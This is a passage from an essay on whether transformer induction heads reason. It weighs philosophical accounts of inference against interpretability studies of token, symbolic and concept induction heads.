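A finite-state machine that listed every state for GPT-2's vocabulary would resemble Block's machine, which uses memory in place of intelligence. The induction head is very different, because nobody wrote down "Okafor" in advance as the response to "Lena", and the head also works on random sequences that no one has seen before. The head would pass Block's test if only lookup tables failed it.

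But the table is only Block's clearest example of a machine that isn't intelligent. In a note, he explains that the machine is unintelligent because its replies are "mere echoes", the products of extremely elementary processing. A machine with the same recordings would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo. Block says it lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he can't say much more. The induction head does apply an abstract principle, but only one, which consists of a match and a copy.

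Block also discusses ELIZA, a short program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA is closer to an induction head than the lookup table is. It stores sentences that contain words such as "my" and reuses them later. If a user says "My boyfriend made me come here" and later types something without a keyword, the program can ask whether that is connected to their boyfriend making them come. This works for sentences that Weizenbaum never anticipated, and it reuses earlier text much as an induction head does. Block calls the program "totally without intelligence". If he is right, then a rule that works on arbitrary words is not enough for reasoning, and the strongest argument in favour of the head is much weaker.

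By Block's standard, the induction head is unintelligent, although it isn't a lookup table. This conclusion applies only to the head, because Block's examples are whole systems that hold conversations, and his argument allows an intelligent system to have very simple parts.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Block leaves open what a system has to do to reason. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives a more definite account. His example is someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained then the streets are wet, and concludes that they are wet. Under what he calls the taking condition, this person infers only if they take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that.

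The condition is meant to separate inference from a mere succession of thoughts. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) describes a depressive who always follows the thought "I am having so much fun" with the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought brings on the second, but the depressive does not treat the fun as evidence of the suffering, so it would be wrong to criticise the second thought as badly supported by the first. In an inference, the thinker bases the conclusion on the premises, and we can hold the thinker responsible for doing this well or badly.

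The induction head seems to fail the condition. Its output depends on the earlier pair, but that isn't enough, because the depressive's second thought also depends on the first. The circuit would also need a state representing that the pair supports "Okafor", and that state would have to help cause the prediction, but the two-head circuit has no such component.

Boghossian allows the taking to be tacit, since people make most inferences quickly and without thinking about evidence. He compares this to unlocking a phone. The owner once learned the steps and now follows them without attention, but tries to recall them when something goes wrong. The head's rule is hardly tacit in this sense. When "Marsh" follows "Lena" and the prediction fails, the head runs the same operation on "Marsh" at the next position without checking its rule.

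Valaris defends a similar condition in *What Reasoning Might Be* (2015), using the example of reading emotions from faces. People do this from subtle cues that they can't identify. Misreading a face is a mistake, but it is more like a visual illusion than hasty or biased reasoning, because the process doesn't reflect the person's own view of the evidence. An induction head's wrong prediction of "Okafor" is much the same kind of mistake.

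This argument excludes more than induction heads. Boghossian rules out machines in general, because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, as well as the visual system and non-human animals. He says he is choosing to study the notion of inference that matters for judging how rational a person is. He grants that a looser notion, a transition sensitive to content, may suit what people call inference in animals and machines. Other philosophers reject the taking condition even for people. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* (2023), argues that it can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. The condition shows that an induction head doesn't reason as a responsible thinker does, but Murfet claimed only that its computation resembles reasoning.

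### Carroll's regress

The best-known difficulty for the taking condition is the regress that Lewis Carroll described. Besson (2019), in *Knowledge of Logical Generality and the Possibility of Deductive Reasoning*, illustrates it with someone who believes that it is day, and that if it is day, it is light. These beliefs permit the conclusion that it is light. Suppose, however, that the reasoner also had to accept the rule behind the step as a further premise:

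1. It is day.
2. If it is day, it is light.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, it is light.

Drawing the conclusion from these three premises requires another rule, which the reasoner would have to accept as a fourth premise, and so on. Reasoning is therefore possible only if some rules operate without first being accepted as premises.

The regress gives some support to the view that an induction head reasons. The head's rule is in the weights and operates directly on the records in the residual stream. A critic can't object that the head never considers or accepts this rule, because people don't consider or accept their most basic rules of reasoning either. Besson reports that many philosophers have concluded from the regress that knowing basic logic is a kind of know-how, or that people don't consciously represent its rules. One of them, Romina Padro, even considers the possibility that no knowledge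 is involved, only something like "habit or instinct". A trained attention head would fit that description quite well.

Boghossian thinks he can keep the taking condition and avoid the regress. A tennis player may intend to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. This general intention guides each stroke without further reasoning about how to apply it. Taking premises to support a conclusion could guide a thinker just as directly. Besson argues instead that someone who reasons from day to light need not apply a general principle of logic at all.

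Even if neither answer works, the regress shows only that some rules of inference must operate without being premises. Rules that aren't rules of inference can operate this way too, such as those in a search pattern or a thermostat, so the regress doesn't show that the head infers. Valaris makes a related point about people. If a reasoner is merely disposed to believe the conclusion on believing the premises, that disposition needs an explanation that shows why the step is rational from the reasoner's point of view. The tennis player has a point of view and wants to return the ball, but the two-head circuit has nothing comparable. The regress is therefore a reply to the objection that the head's rule is not among its premises, but not to the objection that the head has no view of its evidence.

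### How one can change the step

If the head doesn't infer, the obvious alternative is that it associates. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that language models at most associate, using a test that doesn't depend on any particular theory of inference. The test is whether reasons can directly change a transition between thoughts, or only conditioning can. In an example they quote, someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits. The smell now makes this person feel sick, even after they learn that the real cause was poison on the fish.

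They consider four ways of changing what a language model does:

- **Continued training on text.** A toy model that has seen only "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will complete "sleep" with "furiously". After training on the whole of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it stops doing so. Gottlieb and colleagues regard this as extinction.
- **Training on human ratings.** If a model tells users that they have asked a stupid question, raters give the reply a low score, and further training makes it rarer. This resembles counterconditioning, which attaches a new, opposite value to something, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard.
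- **Changing settings such as temperature**, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. This is like putting electrodes in someone's brain. It can disturb any transition, so it reveals nothing about the transition's nature.
- **Chatting.** A user can give the model what look like reasons, and the model often responds appropriately.

Chatting is the hard case, and the one that involves induction heads. Gottlieb and colleagues concede that learning from examples in a prompt "does not look terribly like associative learning", especially if it involves rules. They still deny that chatting changes a transition by giving the model reasons, because they think a thinker must believe a reason to act for it, and a chat doesn't change the model's weights or, therefore, any beliefs it has. They also consider whether a prompt might work rationally by redirecting the model's attention. On the account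 of attention they adopt, this would be rational only if the conclusion of an inference controlled the attention, so we would first have to know whether the model makes inferences.

An induction head responds to changes in the prompt without further training. If someone replaces "Okafor" with "Marsh" at position 8, the head promotes "Marsh" after the second "Lena". To apply the test, one has to distinguish the general rule from the particular step it produces, which here goes from "Lena" to "Okafor".

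Gottlieb and colleagues describe an association as a stored link through which one mental state activates another directly, without a formal rule in between, as the thought of Paris brings up France. The particular step from "Lena" to "Okafor" doesn't fit this description, because the head needs its rule to make it.

Yet the immediate change is poor evidence that the head responds to reasons. Editing the text replaces the old evidence with new evidence, without giving the head a reason to drop its conclusion, and a regex would also return a different word after the same edit. The speed of the change doesn't rule out association either, since a single bad meal is enough to create one. The important test is whether a reason can undo the step while the evidence stays in place. The basic circuit fails that test, as the case of the retracted surname showed.

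The general rule, by contrast, is in the weights, and no edit to the prompt alters it. Training could weaken it, for example on texts in which a repeated word is never followed by the same word twice. By the test of Gottlieb and colleagues, a rule that can be changed by training but not by the prompt is associative. But a person's most basic rules of inference might also count as associative by this test. It's hard to see how one could argue somebody out of modus ponens, since following the argument would probably require it. The test works well for a belief about bananas or lutefisk, but much less well for the rules a thinker uses to respond to reasons.

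The argument from fixed weights is also open to doubt. A person with severe amnesia may follow a short argument and draw the right conclusion without storing any of it in long-term memory. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, along with standing beliefs. If a passing judgement can serve as a reason, a record in the residual stream might do so too, and the fixed weights would not matter. This possibility strengthens the case for reasoning in a whole language model more than in the basic head, which can use the records of earlier pairs but cannot use a reason for disregarding them.

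Gottlieb and colleagues ask about the whole model, not its parts. They point out that human vision depends on inferences in the early visual system, yet nobody thinks a person makes inferences just by seeing. By the same reasoning, an induction head could make inferences without the model making any.

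## The case for replacing the yes-or-no question with measurements

The two sides largely agree about what the idealised circuit does but disagree about what inference requires, and each is right under its own definition. Turing faced a similar problem with the question "Can machines think?" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought it absurd to define the words by common usage, because that would turn the question into an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with what became the Turing test. Some recent writers would likewise replace "does it reason?", but with measurements of how consistent a model's predictions are, or of what goes on inside it.

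### Højer's objection to the word

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, complains that researchers on language models use "reasoning" without a clear meaning. One example is a 2023 survey by Huang and Chang, which defines reasoning as thinking logically and systematically but later includes an informal kind that relies on intuition and common sense. A definition that covers both excludes very little. Højer also argues that the word has come to describe a format, because researchers apply it when a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, whatever process produced the text.

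Most definitions require reasoning to be logical and systematic, and Højer doubts that language models meet this requirement. Training rewards a model for matching how often tokens follow one another in its data, and nothing in that objective makes the model treat logically equivalent texts alike. A model that does treat them alike has picked up a regularity in the data, which may fail in the next case. Højer would therefore replace "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample.

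This change of word would not settle anything about induction heads, because people would still dispute whether they infer in the philosophers' sense. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, respond to the same mismatch in the opposite way. They keep the word and drop the requirement that reasoning be symbolic, arguing that models manage many reasoning tasks without symbolic reasoning. The facts about the models fit either choice, so Højer's proposal to measure consistency is more useful.

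### Two measures of consistency

Højer treats a model as a function that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token. One measure compares the model's predictions for two texts by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any set of outcomes. For a vocabulary of V tokens, this is half the sum of the differences:

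d(P, Q) = ½ × [|P(1) − Q(1)| + … + |P(V) − Q(V)|]

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, then gives them 0.8 and 0.2 when the question is reworded. The distance between the two predictions is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. Identical predictions have a distance of 0, and predictions with no overlap have a distance of 1. Højer calls a model approximately invariant if no change that preserves the logic of a text shifts the model's prediction by more than a small distance ε.

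The other measure, δ, applies to a particular rule, such as modus ponens. Whenever a text contains the rule's premises, the model should give the conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the lowest probability it gives to a correct conclusion is 0.95, then δ is 0.05.

Højer has not yet applied these measures to a model, but plans experiments that train small transformers on synthetic data with a known logical structure. Højer also concedes that the measures show only how stable a model's predictions are.

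In the earlier example, the induction head raised the probability of "Okafor" from 0.001 to about 0.13. That gives a δ of 0.87, a very poor score, although the head did exactly what its rule prescribes. The score is poor because δ measures the whole model, and the other components had given "Okafor" almost no chance. Scoring the head itself requires running the model with and without it and comparing the two probabilities.

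The target of 1 − δ also suits deduction better than induction. After "Lena Okafor" has appeared once, Laplace's rule of succession gives "Okafor" a probability of 2/3, but a model that gave it 0.99 would score better on δ. A better measure for an inductive rule would be how far the prediction is from the probability that the evidence supports.

The distance measure is easier to apply. Suppose we insert 900 tokens of unrelated text between the two occurrences of "Lena". This should make little difference to which surname we expect, but in the idealised head the match's share of attention falls from 0.97 to 0.75. If the boost to the logit shrinks in proportion, from 5 to about 3.9, the probability of "Okafor" falls from 0.13 to about 0.05, a change of about 0.08. The head's rule doesn't depend on how much text lies in between, but the softmax makes the circuit sensitive to it.

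### Renaming the tokens

The main argument for counting the induction head as reasoning was that its rule works whatever the tokens are. The obvious test is to rename the tokens, but an unchanged prediction can then be a failure. Suppose a model gives "Okafor" a probability of 0.9 and "Marsh" 0.02. If "Marsh" replaces "Okafor" throughout the text and the two probabilities swap, the model has followed the rule perfectly, yet the total variation distance between its predictions before and after is 0.88. A model that always predicted "the", regardless of the text, would get a perfect score of 0.

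Renaming the original prediction too before comparing fixes this. The 0.9 for "Okafor" becomes 0.9 for "Marsh", and the distance is 0. The output changes to match the input, a property mathematicians call equivariance, as opposed to invariance, where the output stays the same. This also works if someone changes "Lena" to "Omar" throughout. The prediction contains no "Lena" to rename, so it should remain "Okafor".

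Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, distinguish labelling tasks from copying tasks. In a labelling task, a model might have to say whether two symbols are the same, so CC should get the same label as AA even if C never occurred in training. In a copying task, a short program might store a value under each of two variable names and print one of them. Renaming the variables should not change the output, but renaming the printed value should. They cite earlier work in which transformers learned rules that carried over to unseen symbols but could still fail when they had to output such a symbol. A test with fixed labels would miss that failure, which matters for induction heads because their only function is to output the right symbol.

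One could defend Højer's version by saying that a text about Lena Marsh isn't logically equivalent to one about Lena Okafor, so this renaming isn't a permitted change. But then ε would not test whether the rule depends on the token it copies.

### From "Markov process" to "not reasoning"

Højer describes models as Markov processes to support the claim that they don't reason. The description is correct. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that it fits any model that predicts each token from a limited stretch of preceding text, whatever its internal structure. The state is that whole stretch, so the description doesn't imply that the model forgets everything but the last word.

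Their smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a limit of three tokens per text. This allows 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible texts, each of which is a state. They trained a small transformer on a sequence in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even, and wrote out the full table of its transition probabilities.

Two different programs could produce a perfect table for this task. One stores the correct next digit for each of the eight three-digit strings. The other adds up the digits and checks whether the sum is even. The programs are identical as Markov processes, but only the second does arithmetic. Describing a system as a Markov process specifies which outputs follow which inputs, but not how the system produces them. If the method matters, as Block holds, that description is no evidence about whether the system reasons. A proof-checking computer also fits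 the description, so fitting it can't rule out reasoning.

The size of the table is evidence against the idea that a model merely stores cases. Zekri and colleagues calculate that the table for GPT-3 has about 10^9632 non-zero entries, while the model's training data had about 5 × 10^11 tokens. Training can have covered only a negligible part of the table, so the model must produce the rest by some more general mechanism. An induction head is one such mechanism, since its single rule contributes to the prediction for every text in which a token recurs.

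The same caution applies to flattering descriptions. Poggio and Buchet (2026) respond to the charge that language models are statistical mimics in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, where they say that a transformer is mathematically a programmable computer. This claim is also about the architecture in general, and it does not show what any particular trained circuit does.

Højer's point about guarantees is stronger. Training doesn't enforce logical consistency, and models often violate it, which is a good reason to measure how consistent they are. But an inconsistent model may still contain a reliable circuit that other components sometimes outweigh, and we can only find that out by studying the model's internals.

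### Tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) set out what such research would have to find. They write about understanding, which they take to consist in grasping connections, and divide it into three tiers according to what a model connects.

A model has conceptual understanding when it connects different appearances of the same thing. The evidence for this is a feature, a direction in the model's vectors, that responds to the thing in any wording and responds most strongly to that thing alone. Researchers also have to show that the feature affects the model's behavior. Anthropic's researchers found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they fixed the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the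 bridge.

State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts and, in its dynamic form, tracks changes. The main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on move lists from the board game Othello without giving it the board or the rules. Later researchers trained 64 simple classifiers, one per square, on the model's internal vectors, and these classifiers could tell almost perfectly whether a square was empty or whose disc it held. Editing this internal record made the model propose moves that were legal only on the altered board, so the model was using the record.

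Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that replaces many memorised cases. A small transformer learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 55 + 71 makes 13. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100 percent. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotation. To confirm this, they tracked performance over training with the circuit ablated, and again with everything else ablated.

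Beckmann and Queloz place the induction head just short of principled understanding. They call its procedure "content-agnostic" and an important first step, but say that it does not embody a principle connecting facts. By contrast, a circuit for addition modulo 113 derives the answers to all 12,769 sums from one relation that holds among them. An induction head takes its answer from the text, so if the text contained the error "55 + 71 = 14", the head would promote 14.

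They also don't expect a whole model to belong to one tier, because a language model runs a "motley mix" of mechanisms that vary widely in quality. In research they cite on syllogisms, a circuit that handled logical form correctly was sometimes outweighed by others that responded to content. Models were less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. A yes-or-no answer to whether such a model reasons about syllogisms would be misleading, but researchers can measure how much each mechanism contributed to a given answer.

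### Pattern matching in people

Critics who say that a model "only matches patterns" usually assume that people do something else. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested that assumption with short everyday stories. They gave 142 people and 46 language models questions from a set of 433, in eleven categories such as changes of position and compass directions. Each question had a blank and two options for filling it. In one question, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether the painting is now north or south of Ali.

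People chose the right answer only 71 percent of the time, and irrelevant details strongly affected their answers. They did better on compass directions when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a nearby object such as a painting. In another story, either coffee or stew is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Seventy-nine percent of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1 percent said the stew would. If we treat these percentages as probabilities, changing one irrelevant word moved people's answers by a total variation distance of at least 0.78.

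The models made mistakes similar to people's. Across categories and question formats, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the scores of gemma-4-12b, the model that resembled people most. To find out why, Studdiford and Lupyan looked for attention heads that responded to the relation in a story, such as "north of", and heads that responded to its content, such as "painting". Ablating the content-sensitive heads reduced the model's resemblance to people much more than ablating random heads did, while ablating the relation-sensitive heads reduced it less. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning, in people and in models, relies heavily on pattern matching.

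Some of the human errors may not be failures of reasoning. A reader told about a stew and a stove may reasonably assume that the storyteller means the stew is on the stove. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their errors when they saw a question again, which makes inattention an unlikely cause but is consistent with readers making such assumptions. Resembling people is also different from being accurate, since DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 and 87 percent, well above the human participants, but resembled them less. Ablating content-sensitive heads reduced the models' accuracy more than the other ablations did, but the statistical evidence for this was much weaker than for the effect on resemblance, so the study explains shared mistakes better than it explains correct answers.

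The study still weakens the argument that a process isn't reasoning because it is pattern matching. Anyone who accepts that argument has to say that people often don't reason about stoves and paintings either. The study also weakens the opposing argument that induction heads reason because they apply a rule regardless of content. If everyday reasoning depends this much on content, applying such a rule doesn't make a process resemble it, and the basic induction head is in this respect less like a person than the heads that respond to context.

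### From pattern recognition to step-by-step reasoning

In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (October 2026), Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari treat pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning as ends of one scale. A model's place on the scale depends on c, the number of recent tokens it needs to predict the next one. When c is small, the model can work through a long problem in local steps, but when c is large, it has to recognise a pattern across the whole text.

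They represent the possible steps as a network, with a node for every string of c tokens and an edge for every permitted next token. With two tokens and c = 4 there are 16 nodes and at most 32 edges. A written solution is a path through the network, and a model that has learned all the edges can combine them into paths it has never seen. To cover all but a fraction ε of the paths, the average number of random training examples needed is at most

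number of edges / ε

Covering 95 percent of the paths therefore takes at most 20 examples per edge. The number of paths can grow far faster than the number of edges, so the examples needed can be a small fraction of all the paths. In one experiment, transformers trained on as little as a hundred-billionth of the paths could reproduce more than 95 percent of them.

Nadgir and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations. Versions that wrote out the current equation after every operation, which keeps c small, got 97.3 percent of the answers right. Versions that listed only the operations got 58.7 percent, hardly better than the 56.4 percent for versions that gave the answer directly. When the versions that listed only operations answered correctly, the listed operations were wrong 16.6 percent of the time, so the steps had little to do with the result.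 But when the researchers inserted random operations, the versions that wrote out every equation tended to carry errors forward, and their accuracy fell below that of the versions that never wrote the equation.

Larger models can also solve problems with little recent context. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B kept over 75 percent of their accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks when they could attend only to the prompt and a window of recent text less than 15 percent as long as the full solution.

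An induction head fits poorly on this scale. In the running example, "Lena" is at positions 7 and 100, so a window that includes both must be at least 94 tokens long. If the earlier "Lena" were a thousand tokens back, c would exceed a thousand, and the head would move towards the pattern recognition end of the scale, even though it would be applying the same rule to the same three tokens. Because c measures how far back the relevant text lies, it helps describe long written solutions but not what a single head does with that text.

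### What the numbers are numbers of

A scale can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) therefore begin *Measuring AI Reasoning* by defining reasoning as a search in which each step depends on the previous result, and which stops when a condition that depends on the problem is met. They conclude that the accuracy of final answers is a poor measure, and that researchers should check whether a model's written steps are valid and reflect how it reached the answer. By this definition, an induction head doesn't reason, however consistent it is, because it always performs the same match and copy and doesn't control whether the process continues.

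Without a definition of reasoning, consistency scores can produce absurd rankings, such as placing a regex above people. A regex that finds the last occurrence of a word and returns the word after it passes the renaming test perfectly, while the people in Studdiford and Lupyan's study did badly when coffee was replaced with stew. Turing's replacement question has a similar weakness, since Block's lookup table could pass his test.

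The best reply is that these measurements are useful even if they don't capture reasoning. Researchers can test whether a prediction follows a renamed token, how much it weakens when irrelevant text intervenes, and which component produces it. These are clear questions, and Murfet and Segerie could agree on every answer while still disagreeing about whether to call the behavior reasoning. Højer admits that the measures show only stability, but on this view that is a strength, because a measure of stability is useful to anyone who has to rely on a model's predictions.

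The choice of what to measure still depends on why the question matters. Murfet cared about reasoning because of what it might become with scale. A low ε on pairs of names is little evidence of that. We would learn more by testing whether a rule for repeating tokens can extend to abstract roles, and whether a model can use the result of one such step to start another.

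## Whether induction works on tokens or on abstract roles

An induction head applies its rule to any tokens, but it can only continue a sequence that has occurred before. People can also continue a pattern with items they have never seen in it. After "red blue red" and "dog cat dog", a reader who sees "cup key" will expect "cup". The examples share no words, so the reader is relying on an arrangement of roles in which the third item repeats the first. A head that worked on roles would be closer to what people ordinarily call reasoning than one that has to find an earlier occurrence of the same token.

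### A pattern that literal copying can't continue

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave language models prompts like this one, in which carets separate the items:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The right continuation is "ks", because the third item repeats the first, a rule called ABA. In other prompts the third item repeats the second (ABB), and under that rule the answer here would be "ixe". The items are random tokens, and no two examples in a prompt share any, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

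Literal induction fails on this prompt. The current token is the last caret, and the five carets before it were followed by "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe". An idealised induction head would give each of these a fifth of its attention and give none to "ks", which has appeared only after a line break. A head that matches two tokens instead of one would find no match, because "ixe ^" has not occurred before.

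Meta's Llama-3.1 70B nevertheless answered 95 percent of such prompts correctly after two examples. Psychologists had earlier tested seven-month-old infants on the same patterns and took the results as evidence that the human mind processes symbols.

### The three-stage architecture

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages, each with its own type of attention head:

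| Type of head | Layers | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction head | Early | At the second "iac", finds the first "iac" and records that this item repeats the first one. Does the same for "ptest" |
| Symbolic induction head | Middle | At the final caret, attends to the last item of each example and copies the role recorded there, "first item" |
| Retrieval head | Late | At the final caret, uses that role to find "ks" in the unfinished example and copies it |

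Symbol abstraction heads and ordinary induction heads both compare tokens in their queries and keys. But an induction head copies a token, whereas a symbol abstraction head mainly copies a token's position within the example. Its output is therefore much the same at "iac" and "ptest", even though the tokens differ. A retrieval head matches on a role and copies a token. The model thus finds where the answer is before fetching it, which programmers call indirection.

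To test whether the heads really carry roles, Yang and colleagues used patching, which means copying a head's output from one run of the model into another. They paired each ABA prompt with an ABB prompt made of the same tokens:

```
ilege ^ iac ^ iac
yi ^ ptest ^ ptest
ixe ^ ks ^
```

The answer to both prompts is "ks", but it is the first item in one and the second item in the other. If a head carries the token "ks", then moving its output from the ABB prompt to the ABA prompt should change nothing. If it carries the role "second item", the model should now favour "ixe". The score for a head is the change in the gap between the two logits:

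score = [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] after patching − [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] before patching

Patching had the predicted effect at the last item of each example in early layers and at the final caret in middle layers. Yang and colleagues looked for the retrieval heads by keeping the rule the same and swapping the two tokens in the unfinished example. They found heads in later layers that carry the token itself.

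Ablation showed that the model needs all three types of head. When the researchers removed heads of any one type, starting with the highest-scoring, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same effect.

The roles are also largely independent of the tokens. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the heads' outputs to distinguish the two rules, then tested it on prompts made of entirely different tokens. It was right 98.6 percent of the time for the symbol abstraction heads and 98.1 percent for the symbolic induction heads. The outputs still contain some information about particular tokens. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model more likely approximates the proposed architecture than implements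 it exactly.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same three stages in three smaller models and tracked them as the number of examples grew. With one example, Google's Gemma 2-2B got only 17 percent of the ABA prompts right, yet most of the important heads were already in place. The score of its strongest symbolic induction head on ABB prompts rose from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten. The scores are differences between logits, so patching that head multiplies the odds of the other answer by about 2.5 with one example and about 1,600 with ten.

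Wessel also gave Gemma a prompt with no examples, only two items and their carets, so nothing indicated a rule. The model followed the ABA rule 1 percent of the time, and 56 percent of the time after Wessel patched in the outputs of 16 of its 208 heads from a prompt with ten ABA examples. With outputs from ABB examples, it tended to give the second item instead. In these tests the two prompts ended in the same items, so the patch might have carried information about the answer as well as the rule. Wessel therefore patched symbolic induction heads between one-example and ten-example prompts that had no tokens in common. In Llama 3.1-8B this worked as well as patching between matched prompts, raising accuracy on ABA from 60 to 83 percent in both cases. The effect was about two thirds as large as with matched prompts in Gemma and about half as large in Qwen 3-4B, so the heads in those two models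 seem to carry information about the tokens as well as the role.

### How far these heads resemble induction heads

Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads, which handle roles, are different heads from ordinary induction heads. Across the model's heads, patching scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with prefix-matching scores, the usual measure of an induction head on repeated random tokens. The patching scores correlated much more strongly, at 0.86, with a measure of how much a head contributes to function vectors. A function vector encodes a task the model has picked up from examples, such as giving the opposite of a word, and can make the model perform that task in a new prompt.

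The two kinds of head also seem to find their matches differently. By analogy with an induction head, a symbolic one should attend to positions that came after the same role, but it might instead attend to the same place in the earlier examples, such as the third item. Both accounts make the same predictions for ABA and ABB, so Yang and colleagues tried longer rules such as AABA and ABCB. The similarities among the heads' keys correlated at 0.73 with those expected if the keys encoded place, and at 0.29 with those expected if they encoded the previous role. For queries, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.33. The symbolic heads perform induction only in the broad sense of using earlier examples to predict what comes next.

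Wessel describes the task as essentially a table with three columns and a copy operation, which makes the process look simpler than "abstract reasoning" suggests. A short program could check which earlier column the third one repeats, then copy the entry from that column in the last row. Someone who thinks an induction head only copies could say that this circuit also only copies, though how it chooses what to copy takes longer to describe.

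Yang and colleagues found the same arrangement of early, middle and late heads in two harder tasks. One used letter strings. For example, given that "i j k" becomes "i j l", the model has to turn "w x y" into "w x z". Copying can't supply the "z". Apparently, retrieval heads fetch the "y" and later MLP layers replace it with the next letter. The other task used synonyms and antonyms, and the heads that mattered most for one relation tended not to matter for the other. The heads' symbolic induction scores for the two relations had a correlation of −0.63. The model seems to use the same general strategy for both relations but different heads, whereas a fully general mechanism for roles would use the same ones.

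Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. With ten examples, all the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were almost perfect on ABA and ABB, and all had the three types of head. The four GPT-2 models did badly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. Yet GPT-2 small has heads that pass the test for ordinary induction, so induction heads alone aren't enough to continue an abstract pattern.

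### Which training data produce abstract roles

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. Each prompt contained one complete example and the first two items of another. To test whether a network used an abstract role, they edited its internal vectors at the third item, subtracting the average vector for ABA prompts and adding the average for ABB prompts, or the reverse. Their flip rate is the share of cases in which the network then gave the answer that the opposite rule required.

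More varied training data raised it sharply:

| What Li and Webb varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Number of training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens that always had the same role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

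The networks with only 200 training prompts failed on new ones. The others are more informative because networks with low flip rates could still answer new prompts correctly. For example, when every token always had the same role in training, accuracy on similar prompts was near its maximum. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks trained on 100 tokens failed, but those trained on much larger vocabularies still followed the rule.

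With 50 tokens and no fixed roles, a network the size of GPT-2 small reached 95 percent accuracy while its flip rate was still zero. The flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. Li and Webb conclude that the network began with a statistical solution and later replaced it with a symbolic one.

In the early solution, the network may have learned a separate response to each possible example. Fifty tokens give 50 × 49, or 2,450, ordered pairs, and each pair can appear under either rule, so there are only 4,900 possible examples. Each would occur about 400 times in two million training prompts. The learned responses would also work on new prompts, because the example in a new prompt would almost always be familiar. With 500 tokens there are 499,000 possible examples, each occurring only about four times, so a general rule would be much more efficient.

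A two-layer network less than a hundredth of the size skipped the early phase and had a flip rate of 96 percent by the time it was accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and continue it.

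Li and Webb's transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but neither symbolic induction heads nor retrieval heads. They stored the two items of the unfinished example in separate parts of the residual stream, then rotated the one the rule called for into the part that determines the output. Even a plain MLP, which has no attention and therefore no induction heads, reached a flip rate of 100 percent, so induction heads are not necessary for this sort of abstraction. Nobody yet knows how the MLP represents the roles.

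### Copying meanings

Some heads are abstract in a different way, because they copy a word's meaning and not the tokens that spell it. These are the word-level heads described earlier, which Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads. They found these heads using words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before such a word recurs, a token induction head makes "w" more likely, while a concept induction head makes "ax" more likely one step later, which suggests that it carries the whole word. Concept induction heads also tend to attend to the word's last token, where models usually store its meaning.

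Ablating token induction heads leaves the concept route in place. With 32 of them ablated, Llama-2-7b was prompted to repeat a sentence containing "my comments to his lines" and wrote "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b, prompted to repeat a short Python loop, condensed it into a single line that does the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that led one patient to read "canary" as "parrot".

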